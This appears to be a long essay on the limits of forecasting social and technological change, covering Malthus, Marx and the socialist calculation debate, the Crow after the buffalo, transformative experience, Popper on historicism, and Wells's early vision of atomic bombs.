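The 1801 census and the parish registers published with it showed that the population had been growing fast for much of the eighteenth century and that its growth was speeding up. This evidence persuaded Malthus that in some countries late marriage did more than early death to limit numbers. He later wrote that high wages might lead to "a decided improvement in the modes of subsistence" rather than to larger families. This is close to what happened at the end of the nineteenth century, but he still did not expect growth to go on indefinitely.

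Coal was also well known. Wrigley writes in a VoxEU article that by the end of the seventeenth century, shipping it from the Tyne to London took up about half the tonnage of the merchant navy. Ricardo discussed steam engines in letters in 1820. According to *The Coal Question Before Jevons* (2019), some liberals in the early nineteenth century thought that coal refuted Malthus, because they believed the supply was inexhaustible. Others expected it to run out, and a parliamentary committee took evidence on the question in 1830. So at least a few people had seen that coal could lift the limit set by land, although the optimists were wrong about how much there was.

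It was harder to see that coal could lift *every* limit on energy. Wrigley quotes Mokyr's remark that eighteenth-century people would have found it absurd to think that a horse on a treadmill and a fire under a lime kiln "were in some sense doing the same thing". Physicists did not establish that heat and mechanical work are interchangeable until the 1840s. An economist in 1800 could have worked out how many acres of woodland a ton of coal replaced. But to see that coal might also replace horses, and free the fields that fed them, he would have had to expect much more of the steam engine, which was then used mostly to pump water.

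The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay did much better in 1830 with hardly any theory. Reviewing a gloomy book by the poet Robert Southey, he denied that England was poorer than in 1790 and said that, apart from a few setbacks, it had been growing richer almost constantly: "A single breaker may recede; but the tide is evidently coming in." He also suggested that by 1930 there might be fifty million people, "better fed, clad, and lodged than the English of our time". Conversable Economist's *Macaulay on Economic Progress 100 Years Before Keynes* (2019) reprints the passage.

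They were better fed, and the number was close. According to Vision of Britain, the 1931 census counted 40 million people in England and Wales, and the 1911 figures add just over nine million for Scotland and Ireland.

But Macaulay gave no reason why growth should continue. A Dutch writer in the 1660s could have looked back on decades of growth, partly fuelled by peat, and written much the same thing, yet the Dutch economy stagnated in the following century. To tell the two cases apart, Macaulay's readers would have needed to know whether English growth rested on something the Dutch had lacked. Wrigley's answer, written 180 years later, is that English miners had a far larger store of energy to draw on.

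## Marx's refusal to describe communism, and the forecasts others made

Karl Marx accused Ricardo of a more general mistake than overlooking coal, that of naively taking the conflict between wages and profits for a law of nature. Marx thought this conflict belonged only to capitalism, in which private owners hold the land and factories and most other people work for wages. He expected workers to overthrow capitalism and replace it with communism, in which society as a whole would own them. In his *Afterword to the Second German Edition* of *Capital* (1873), Marx quoted with approval a Russian reviewer who had written that for Marx "every historical period has laws of its own". The reviewer gave the example that Marx thought each stage of development has its own law of population, rather than the single law Malthus saw.

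The Industrial Revolution changed what people could produce. Marx expected communism to change what they wanted as well, including why they worked.

### No recipes for the future

Marx wrote at great length about capitalism and very little about what would replace it. When a French journal complained about this, he joked in the same afterword that it had reproached him, "imagine!", for analysing actual facts instead of writing recipes "for the cook-shops of the future".

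The joke is not an argument, but Marx had supplied one in 1859, in a preface that Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Marx's Critique of the Gotha Program on Capitalism vs. Communism* quotes. He wrote there that the way people produce their material life "conditions the general process of social, political and intellectual life". Applied to forecasting, this gives:

1. The way people make a living shapes what they want and how they think.
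2. Communism would change the way people make a living.
3. So people who grew up under capitalism cannot say in any detail what people under communism will want or think.

This is close to Yudkowsky's foundation loss, with economic life as the only foundation.

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, applied the same reasoning to marriage in *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884). Engels thought that wives tolerated unfaithful husbands because they depended on them for money. This dependence also gave husbands their authority and helped to make marriage indissoluble, so he expected all of this to disappear with capitalism. He wrote that conjecture about relations between the sexes after capitalism was "mainly of a negative character, limited for the most part to what will disappear". He left the rest to a future generation of men who had never bought a woman's surrender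 and women who had never refused a lover for fear of the economic consequences. He expected these people to "care precious little what anybody today thinks they ought to do".

Engels's reason concerns what people will want, whereas Karl Popper later argued that nobody can predict what people will know. A sensible rule follows from Engels's reason. If you know what causes an arrangement, you can predict that it will end when the cause does, even if you don't know what will replace it. Engels broke this rule when he predicted that equality would make men faithful sooner than it would make women take several husbands. He made this prediction "according to all previous experience", but that experience came from societies whose conditions he expected to disappear.

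The rule is only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of the cause. Engels said that full freedom of marriage could become general only after capitalist production was abolished. In most capitalist countries, wives have since gained the same legal standing as husbands, and either spouse can end the marriage. Women's own wages probably contributed a lot to this change, so Engels may have been right that economic dependence restricted freedom of marriage, but wrong that ending it required abolishing capitalism.

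### What Marx predicted anyway

Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), his notes on the draft programme of the German workers' party, describes in some detail how a communist society would divide what it produces. The society first replaces worn-out equipment, sets something aside for expansion and keeps a reserve against accidents. It then provides for administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. Workers share the rest. Each receives a certificate for the hours he has worked, minus a deduction for the common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. If the deduction is a quarter, somebody who works 40 hours can take home goods that took 30 hours to make.

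Marx thought this system had obvious faults. A strong worker would earn more than a weak one, and a father would have to feed his children on the same certificate that a single man spent on himself. But he considered these faults inevitable in the "first phase" of communism, when society still carried the "birthmarks" of capitalism. In a "higher phase" people would contribute what they could and take what they needed. First, goods would have to become far more plentiful, the division of labour would have to stop enslaving people, and work would have to become "life's prime want". Marx did not say what institutions the higher phase would have.

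Marx therefore stopped giving details at about the point where he expected people's motives to change. He said a good deal about certificates, which suit people who still want payment for their work, but gave only a principle and a list of conditions for the people who would come later. This is consistent with his theory, and it is more useful than a flat refusal because readers can see which forecasts depend on people staying as they are.

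Marx also made two testable predictions. He expected that administration would cost much less than under capitalism from the outset and that this cost would keep falling, while spending on schools and health services would grow.

The journal *Die Neue Zeit* first published Marx's notes, in abridged form, in its 1890–91 volume. German readers got his sketch of communism at about the same time as a much less favorable one.

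### Richter's Berlin

Eugen Richter was a liberal member of the German parliament who opposed nearly all government spending, whether Bismarck or the socialists proposed it. His *Pictures of the Socialistic Future* (1891) is a satirical novel written as the diary of a Berlin workman, an ardent socialist who lives through the revolution he hoped for and gradually loses faith in it. Richter asks who will work hard when there are no profits, who will leave the work to others, and what officials will do with their power.

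The economist Bryan Caplan, who introduced a modern edition of Richter's novel, singles out its prediction that the victorious socialists would face a mass exodus, ban emigration and enforce the ban with deadly violence. Seventy years later, after millions had left for the West, East Germany built the Berlin Wall and its guards shot people who tried to cross.

Richter assumed that people would go on wanting what they wanted in 1891. A reviewer for the *Spectator* wrote that the book fairly stated the result of socialism "if men remain as they are now", but that Richter's opponents were free to call this assumption unwarranted. Karl Kautsky, a leading Marxist writer, took a similar view in 1898, writing that if socialism was a social necessity and it clashed with human nature, human nature would have to adjust.

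### Mises and the price of steel

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises quoted Kautsky's remark and called it "sheer Utopianism". He too expected ordinary motives to persist, so that managers who owned nothing would show little initiative. But he thought that even if everyone under socialism worked as eagerly as under competition, the planners would still fail, because they would not know what anything cost.

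His main example was a railway, and invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose a tunnel through a mountain takes 2 million hours of labour and 5,000 tons of steel, while a longer line around it takes 1.5 million hours and 8,000 tons. The tunnel saves 3,000 tons of steel but uses 500,000 more hours, so it is more economical only if a ton of steel is worth more than about 167 hours of work.

| If a ton of steel is worth | Tunnel costs | Longer line costs |
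|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2.5 million hours | 2.3 million hours |
| 200 hours | 3.0 million hours | 3.1 million hours |

Engineers cannot settle which row is right, because that depends on what else people could do with the steel and the labour. In a market, shipbuilders, bridge builders and plough makers all bid for steel, and the railway company only has to look up the price. Mises argued that if the state owns all the steel, nobody bids for it, so it has no price.

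Many socialists proposed to count the hours of labour that went into the steel. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour. The first needs eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, and the second needs nine hours and one unit. Each unit takes an hour to obtain, so a planner who counts hours would value the products equally, even if the material were about to run out. In a market, the material's price would rise, and the product that used more of it would become more expensive.

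Mises argued that socialist planners could still decide whether they would rather have wine or oil, but would be "groping in the dark" about how best to produce either. He concluded that socialism was "the abolition of rational economy".

Marx's reason for refusing to forecast does not affect this argument, which applies even to planners and workers of perfect goodwill, as long as they want more than they can have. The argument does assume a limit on intelligence, since Mises wrote that one person's mind, however cunning, is too weak to weigh innumerable possibilities of production. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, reply that something other than a human mind could do the weighing, and maintain that the computers of their day could already plan an economy using hours of labour as the unit.

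Mises also wrote, much more speculatively, that human rationality had developed out of economic life, and he wondered whether "logic in thought itself" could survive without it. Although Mises was a critic of Marx, this is a very Marxist argument from foundation loss. It is also a bad one, because people would still be able to do arithmetic after abolishing the steel market.

### Lange's planning board

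The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936. He credited Mises with raising the problem and agreed that planners needed prices, but denied that prices required private owners. A planning board could announce a price for steel and instruct managers to produce as cheaply as possible at the announced prices. If managers ordered more steel than there was, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. In the railway example, the board might begin at 100 hours a ton. Managers would choose designs that used a lot of steel, and it would run short. Once the board had raised the price to 200, the railway's manager would dig the tunnel.

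*Capitalism as socialism* traces the elements of Lange's case to economists who were not socialists, some of whom opposed socialism. Lange defended a system with prices, wages and cost-conscious managers, which Marx might not have recognised. The system depended on how those managers behaved. In 1940 Friedrich Hayek, who was on Mises's side, brought back the ordinary motives that Mises had set aside. He asked what would motivate the managers, what would stop them from cheating, and how many officials it would take to check whether they had found the cheapest method.

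Kowalik (1987) recounts in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange promised to answer Hayek that autumn but did so only about 25 years later. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that a computer could now find the right prices "in less than a second". He did not discuss what managers would tell the computer. But he granted that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, under capitalism or socialism, because investment changes incomes, techniques and wants. He pointed out that the television industry created the demand for television sets. A railway planner has the same problem on a small scale, because the current price of steel was set before the railway existed.

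Economists still disagree about who won the debate. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the usual post-war account was that Lange won, because trial and error could work in principle. A later account held that the two sides had addressed different questions. Lange showed that planners could find the right prices if tastes and techniques did not change, but Mises had already accepted in 1920 that an unchanging economy could do without calculation.

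### The Soviet record

Soviet planners took over nearly the whole economy from the late 1920s, and the results fit Mises's prediction of waste and shortages fairly well. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reports that the government set 22 million prices, yet 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were, by official count, missing from the state's distribution system. He repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully balanced plan for the following year would take 30,000 years to prepare, even with computers. Maltsev is a partisan, and the count of missing goods comes from the regime's last years, when it was at its worst.

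Mises had also written that under socialism there could be "no economy whatsoever". Taken literally, this was wrong. The Soviet economy supplied an army that helped to defeat Germany, and it put the first satellite into orbit. Mises's admirers can say that Soviet planners never attempted what he had declared impossible, because they used money and could look up prices abroad. Mises himself wrote in 1920 that conditions in Soviet Russia proved nothing, partly because people there still traded for money. But if the Soviet economy did not test his claim, its empty shops cannot be used as evidence for it.

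Richter correctly predicted the exodus and the closed border, but not how the regime would end. In his novel, anarchy at home and invasion from abroad bring on a counter-revolution that destroys it. The Soviet government won its civil war, survived the invasion of 1941 and lasted until 1991. East Germany owed its socialism mainly to the Soviet army, and it collapsed in peacetime with very little violence. Richter also underestimated how long such a government could last and how cruel it could be, and he imagined nothing like Stalin's terror.

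Marx's prediction about administration failed badly, judging by the 22 million prices. Spending on schools and health did grow, but it grew in capitalist countries too.

His reticence also had a drawback. Mises complained that socialists had taken power in Russia and Hungary without having discussed how they would calculate. Lenin proposed bookkeeping and statistics, and wanted to bring back the "bourgeois experts" to help. Hayek, in *The Nature and History of the Problem* (1935), likewise thought people had long assumed "uncritically" that socialism would be a rational way to run a society. Marx may have been wise not to design institutions for people he couldn't imagine, but the Russians of 1918 had grown up under the old conditions, so even on Marx's theory somebody could have designed institutions for them.

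### One hit among many misses

Caplan, writing on Econlib (2010), says that political books from around 1900 usually make him think how little their authors knew, but that Richter is "just the opposite". With so many authors making predictions, one was likely to be right by luck. If a hundred authors each make one bold, independent prediction with a 2 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The book that a publisher reissues a century later will be one whose prediction came true.

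Richter's forecast of a ban on emigration was more than a lucky guess, because a reader in 1891 could have checked the reasoning behind it. If a government levels incomes, its most skilled workers gain by leaving, but the government needs them and controls the border. Even well-meaning officials would feel pressure to stop them. In a passage that the publisher of Richter's novel quotes, Caplan goes further and says that "self-righteous brutality was the purists' plan all along". The Berlin Wall is much weaker evidence for that claim than for the pressure to stop emigration.

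Mises's success is less likely to have been luck, because others had seen the problem before him. Hoff (1949), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, found it in the German economist H. H. Gossen's work of 1854 and in a 1902 article that the Dutch economist N. G. Pierson wrote against Kautsky. Economists who share a theory tend to reach the same conclusions, but these economists at least reached theirs by reasoning.

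### Was Marx's theory tested?

A Marxist can say that the Soviet Union never met Marx's conditions. It was a poor country, its people worked for wages, and work had not become anybody's prime want. Kowalik notes that in 1943 Lange described the Soviet system as a war economy, in which politicians subordinated everything to rapid industrialisation and preparation for war. On the Marxist's view, Soviet citizens kept their ordinary motives, as the theory implies they would, because the conditions that mattered had not changed.

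This defends the claim that motives would change *if* work and wealth were transformed so thoroughly, but not the expectation that taking the factories from their owners would bring about that transformation. People who joined the revolution needed to know whether it would. Lange seems to have grown warier of such expectations. *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism* reports his conclusion that reformers' visions are worth little compared with social experience.

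The Soviet Union tested part of the theory. Engels had asked his readers to wait for a generation that had never known capitalist property. By 1980 nearly every Soviet worker had been born after the revolution, and most had never had a private employer. They still wanted better flats and queued for meat. If living conditions shape motives at all, scarcity seems to have mattered more here than ownership. Richter therefore only needed good reason to doubt that a revolution in Germany would bring abundance. He did not need to know whether abundance would change people.

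## The Crow and the end of the buffalo

Soviet citizens still wanted better flats after the revolution, but the Crow, a people of the American West, lost most of what they had wanted within a single lifetime. They lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes to hold their hunting grounds. By the end of the nineteenth century the buffalo were gone, and the United States had pushed the Crow onto a reservation where they could neither hunt nor make war. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks how people can go on when nothing they were brought up to do well counts as success any more.

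### "After this nothing happened"

Lear begins with a remark by the Crow chief Plenty Coups, who was born around 1848 and told his life story to the writer Frank B. Linderman in the late 1920s. Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them again. He added, "After this nothing happened." In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear recalls hearing the historian William Cronon quote these words at a talk in the late 1980s. They upset him, and then he forgot about them for ten or fifteen years.

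Lear takes the words more literally than the obvious explanation, that an old man was depressed, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in a review for The New York Review of Books. A Crow man won honour by "counting coup", or performing certain brave acts against an enemy. Public Discourse quotes Linderman's list of these acts. The most honourable was to strike an armed and fighting enemy with a stick, whip or bow before harming him in any other way. Others were to take a living enemy's weapons or to steal a horse tied to a lodge in his camp. A warrior could also plant a special stick in the ground during a battle, and then had to hold that line or die there.

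Lear thinks these customs had a practical purpose. The Crow followed the herds, so their territory moved, and they needed their rivals to recognise a boundary that had no fence. A warrior who counted coup forced an enemy to recognise that boundary. Once war between the tribes ended, Lear writes, "nothing can count as counting coups".

To explain how this differs from ordinary failure, he imagines a woman who orders a buffalo burger at her favourite restaurant. The waiter tells her that she ate the last buffalo a week ago. She has still placed an order, even though the restaurant can't fill it. If restaurants no longer existed, she could say the same words to anyone, but nothing she did would count as ordering.

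This is conceptual change, though it would have made only some forecasts impossible to judge. If someone had predicted in 1850 that Crow warriors would count a hundred coups in 1920, he would have been wrong, because they counted none. But if he had predicted that the young men of 1920 would be braver than their grandfathers, nobody could have said whether he was right, because the Crow no longer performed the deeds by which they had compared men's bravery.

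The loss was so complete because nearly everything in Crow life depended on war. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century. Lowie wrote that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploit, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and success in war was the main thing people prayed for. Even fatherhood became unclear, because a Crow father was supposed to teach his sons to be warriors. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." By contrast, if concert halls closed for ever, a violinist would lose what mattered most to her, but she could still be a good mother or make money.

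### Impossible or unintelligible?

Dreyfus (2009), also a philosopher, objects in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* that Lear wavers between two kinds of loss. A man who loses the woman he loves can't have the life he wants, but he still knows why he wanted it. A man who falls out of love can no longer see what he saw in the woman, and would be embarrassed to have her back. Dreyfus says that only the second man's old life has become unintelligible. In both of Lear's restaurant stories, the customer's old habit has only become impossible, because she can miss restaurants just as she can miss buffalo. To find the habit unintelligible, she would have to become a crusading vegetarian who couldn't conceive of anyone ordering buffalo.

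Plenty Coups buried his coup stick in the grave of the unknown soldier, and Dreyfus asks what he meant by it. Plenty Coups may have meant that nobody could live by heroic fighting any more, or that he no longer understood why people would fight over territory and scalp each other.

The remark to Linderman suggests the former, since people don't lose heart when something they no longer care about ends. The Crow still had their concepts but had nothing new to describe with them. Plenty Coups could still tell Linderman about the old life, and a reader who has never seen a buffalo can understand what counting coup was. Lear's claim that the Crow "lost the concepts with which they would construct a narrative" is therefore too strong.

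A historian might also worry that Lear builds too much on one sentence, which Linderman recorded in English decades after the events. Plenty Coups became a successful farmer and negotiated for his people in Washington, so a good deal did happen. He may have meant only that he didn't care to talk about it. But Lear's general point doesn't depend on the sentence's exact meaning, because what Lowie saw supports it independently.

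### The chickadee's advice

As a boy, Plenty Coups followed the Crow custom of seeking a revelation in a dream in the wilderness, and told the elders what he had dreamt. According to The Museum of Dreams, the wisest of them, Yellow-Bear, took it to mean that the buffalo would disappear and white men would take control. But the dream also featured a chickadee, a small bird that the Crow thought could foretell events. Yellow-Bear advised the Crow to listen and learn from others as the chickadee does.

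This was an excellent forecast of events. The elders may have had ordinary evidence for it too, since Plenty Coups later recalled that white people were already crowding other tribes into Crow country when the Crow chose which side to take. Yellow-Bear could not tell the Crow what a good life without buffalo would be like, but the advice was useful because they could follow it without knowing that.

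Lear calls the attitude behind it *radical hope*, which is hope for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". The Crow hoped that something would be worth doing after everything they valued had gone, but they couldn't describe it, whereas a patient who hopes to recover knows what health is. Taylor is unsure whether people can sustain such a hope without faith in something definite, such as God or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them, so their case doesn't show whether hope can last without such faith.

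Plenty Coups used the dream to argue for cooperating with the United States. The Crow fought alongside the army against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho, and later gave up the hunting life and settled as farmers. He said they did this because "this course was the only one which might save our beautiful country", not out of love for the white man or hatred of the other tribes. He urged young Crow to go to university, telling them, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." In the early twentieth century he led delegations of the tribe's lawyers to Washington, where they lobbied successfully to keep control of large territories.

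Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader whose people defeated General Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876, thought cooperating with the government was dishonourable. He surrendered in 1881, and reservation police killed him in 1890. Lear declines to say which chief was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly. Others might call Plenty Coups's policy collaboration, and the government's record of breaking its agreements with Native Americans gives some support to that charge.

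The results favour Plenty Coups, but less clearly than they seem to. The Sioux also survive as a people, so the Crow's survival doesn't show that cooperation saved them. The two chiefs also faced different choices, because the Crow could gain from an alliance with the United States against the Sioux, their old enemies, even if the dream was wrong about everything else.

Lear argues that it took courage to give up fighting. For a warrior, courage had meant standing by his stick. Drawing on Aristotle, Lear proposes a "thinner" kind, which means facing a situation clearly and acting well without fully understanding one's goal. Someone who predicted in 1850 that the Crow would still admire courage in 1920 would have been right in this thin sense, but he couldn't have said that a brave man would by then be one who argued a land case in Washington.

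### Dracula's offer

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raises a similar problem about a single person's choices in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) introduces the problem with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. You have only one chance to accept, and you can never change back. Your friends who have accepted say they love their new lives, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why.

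In the standard theory of rational choice, you decide by working out how much you would value each possible result, multiplying that value by the result's probability and adding up the products. Paul thinks that in personal decisions people find these values by imagining what each result would be like. Nobody can imagine a wholly new kind of experience, just as nobody can explain pale blue to a person who has never seen colours, so you have no value to put into the calculation. Becoming a vampire would also change what you want. You now find drinking blood disgusting and would later enjoy it, so even if you could imagine the experience, you would still have to decide which reaction to count.

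Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes both what a person knows and what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She suggests that people can still rationally choose such an experience if they do so to discover what it is like. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) reports that few philosophers accepted this. If the unknown quality of an experience might outweigh all its known advantages, it might also outweigh the value of discovery.

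### Asking those who have changed

The most common reply to Paul is that you can ask other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa of a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what it is like. Other people's enjoyment gives you a good reason to look, even if you don't know what is inside.

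Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, applies this to parenthood. He had been trying to decide whether to adopt a child for more than ten years. He supposes that 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3 and 30 per cent value it at −12. Somebody with no reason to think herself unusual can use these figures as the chances for her own case:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

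If she values staying childless at 0, she should stay childless, even though seven in ten parents are glad they had children. She has learned how much she would probably value parenthood without learning what it is like.

Paul answers that a person who decides this way lets statistics about strangers settle a deeply personal choice. The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts this in *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), where a vampire points out that nobody would refuse antibiotics because the evidence for them came from other people's bodies. She adds that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, so you may learn more about your own future from other people's reports than from imagining it.

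A better objection, from the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that you may not know which people resemble you. Bloom describes a study of 22 countries which found that parents in Norway and Hungary were happier than childless people, while parents in the United States were less happy, by the widest margin of any country studied. A woman in Oslo who relied on American figures could easily make the wrong choice. Parents also reported more meaning in their lives, so the answer also depends on whether she asks them about happiness or meaning.

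The chickadee also advised learning from others, and the Crow could watch what was happening to neighbouring tribes. But those tribes could tell them little about how to live well afterwards, because they were just finding out themselves.

### Whose values should count?

Even if you learned from testimony exactly how your values would change, you would still have to decide whether to judge the result by your present values or your later ones. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome.

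One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. At present she would find police work frustrating, because it leaves little room to make her own decisions. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so if she joined, she would probably come to like it.

Some invented figures show what the weights do. Say that Aneri values the conservation job at 8, now and later. She values police work at 3 now, but would value it at 9 once she had joined. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has the rest, then

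value of joining the police = 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

This is more than 8 only if *w* is less than one sixth. With equal weights, police work scores 6, so she should choose conservation.

Pettigrew thinks that rationality leaves people largely free to set these weights. He argues that even past selves may have a claim, especially if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He compares this to a young woman who leans slightly against going to university, but goes because her late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and would have wanted her to go. By the same reasoning, Crow farmers might have owed something to the warriors who had died holding the land.

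In a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. She also doubts that anyone can measure the values of different selves on one scale. Aneri's 3 and 9 must be in the same units for their average to mean anything. Pettigrew offers ways of matching the scales, and this seems feasible for Aneri because she wants a satisfying job throughout. It is harder to see how to compare a warrior's contempt for farming with his grandson's satisfaction in a good harvest.

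### Predicting events and predicting judgments

People can foresee what will happen without foreseeing how anyone will value it. Yellow-Bear did this when he predicted the end of the buffalo. Macaulay got both right in 1830, because the English of 1930 still wanted the better food, clothes and housing he had forecast.

A change in values can also be predictable. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the finished book was poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. She can predict how she would judge either choice and still not know which to make.

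People may even predict their feelings about transformative experiences as well as they do about familiar ones. Villiger cites an analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) that combined earlier studies and found no difference in accuracy. This is only mildly encouraging if Bloom's vampire is right that people are generally bad at predicting their own happiness.

Pettigrew's method requires a list of the values a person might come to have. A prospective parent can make one by asking parents. The Crow elders of the 1850s could not have listed winning a land case among the deeds a man might be proud of, because no Crow had ever won one. Decision theorists call it *awareness growth* when people discover possibilities that were missing from their list.

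Pettigrew writes in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that whole societies face the same problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. They can't ask the people whose values will have changed, because those people don't exist yet. Engels left the question of marriage to a future generation partly for this reason. Hopster adds in *Future value change* (2022) that the range of values people might come to hold is vast.

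Knowing for certain that people will approve of a change still doesn't settle whether it would be good. Bloom quotes a passage from Paul's book in which a vegetarian Buddhist who was bitten by a vampire against her will now says she loves being one. If everyone who is bitten feels the same, you can be sure you would be content too. But Bloom replies to his vampire friend that he believes it is wrong to treat people as food, and he doesn't want to become someone who thinks otherwise.

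## Atomic weapons: forecasts before and after 1945

The Crow elders could not have listed deeds that no Crow had yet thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper held that people similarly cannot predict future scientific discoveries, and that this makes it impossible to predict history. If he was right, the future was unpredictable long before anyone imagined superhuman minds, and Vinge did not need the comparison with goldfish to argue that it is.

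Atomic weapons are a good test case because people made forecasts about them at nearly every stage. A novelist described atomic bombs 31 years before anyone built one, and a great physicist dismissed atomic power twelve years before Hiroshima. Once the bomb existed, others forecast its effect on politics.

### Popper's argument

Popper attacked what he called *historicism*, the belief that one can discover laws of history and use them to forecast where it is going. Marx was one of his main targets. He summed up his case in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. In outline:

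1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Malthus, who could not account for what people would later learn about growing food. Popper admitted that this reason was not a logical proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere, and that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, even a superintelligence could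 not foresee its own discoveries, though it might foresee human ones.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre borrows an example from Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked by a friend what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that needs a radically new concept, because predicting it requires saying what it is. He exempts inventions that only combine familiar ideas. Anyone who knew about birds and machines could think of a flying machine, so Jules Verne could write about one before engineers could build it. MacIntyre adds that Verne only foretold such machines, without rational grounds for expecting them.

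MacIntyre also argues from Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can sort all the provable statements of arithmetic from the unprovable ones. He infers that no computer program could pick out statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result rules out only a program that is right about every statement, and MacIntyre's program would have to find only some of those that will be proved. Many mathematicians have expected somebody to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody has yet done so.

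Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then we have none of it now, but that doesn't tell us how much of it there will be. The column compares this to a professor warning his class that they cannot know the answers to questions they do not know the answers to, which is true even if they know every answer on the exam. The columnist still expects plenty of surprises because there have been plenty before, but this is an ordinary inference from experience, and Popper thought he had a stronger argument than that.

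A forecaster can also say something useful about a discovery without making it. According to the same column, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Popper's Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads and guessed what they would do with it.

Step 3 claims more than the premises support, because knowledge is only one influence on history. Popper conceded that his argument applied to developments only so far as new knowledge might influence them, and that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. MacIntyre also accepted a more modest kind of prediction, as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* points out, although in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) he had concluded that attempts at scientific explanation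 in those fields were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this conclusion would rule out any social science, a consequence MacIntyre had more or less stated himself.

Popper's argument is therefore a warning that an unforeseen discovery can upset a long-range forecast. How much this matters depends on how much people can say about a discovery before anyone makes it.

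### From radium to the chain reaction

Radioactive atoms break down by themselves into atoms of other elements, giving off energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked this out with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, explained it to the public in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). An ounce of radium holds vastly more energy than an ounce of coal, but it takes about 1,600 years for half of the radium to break down, and nobody then knew how to speed up the process.

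H. G. Wells supposed that somebody would find out how to release atomic energy. He dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book, and JF Ptak Science Books (2018) notes that few books are dedicated to another book. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) recognised his debt to Soddy in May 1914. A professor in the novel shows his audience a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium and tells them it holds at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. His figure was cautious, since the uranium would release as much energy as about 1,100 tons of coal if every atom split.

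In the story, a scientist called Holsten learns in 1933 how to set off the breakdown of atoms. Clean atomic engines transform life in the 1950s, and then England and France fight Germany and Austria in a war that destroys the great cities. *Best 1914 Adventures (3)* (Glenn, 2019) describes the conference that follows, where monarchs, presidents, scientists and powerful journalists meet to save civilisation. They set up a world government, and in time most people become artists because they no longer need to work.

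Wells's bomb would seem odd to a modern physicist because it keeps exploding, with no more force at any moment than ordinary high explosive. It contains an invented element, in effect a faster-decaying radium, that gives off half its energy in seventeen days, half the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on. After 170 days, or ten such periods, it is still exploding at about a thousandth of its original rate.

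| | Wells's novel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Key scientific steps | Holsten's discovery, 1933 | Idea of a chain reaction, 1933; discovery of fission, 1938 |
| First practical use | Engines, 1953 | Bombs, 1945 |
| Length of the explosion | Months or years | About a millionth of a second |
| Delivery | An airman throws the bomb out by hand | Bombers, later missiles |
| First atomic war | 1956, many cities | 1945, two cities |
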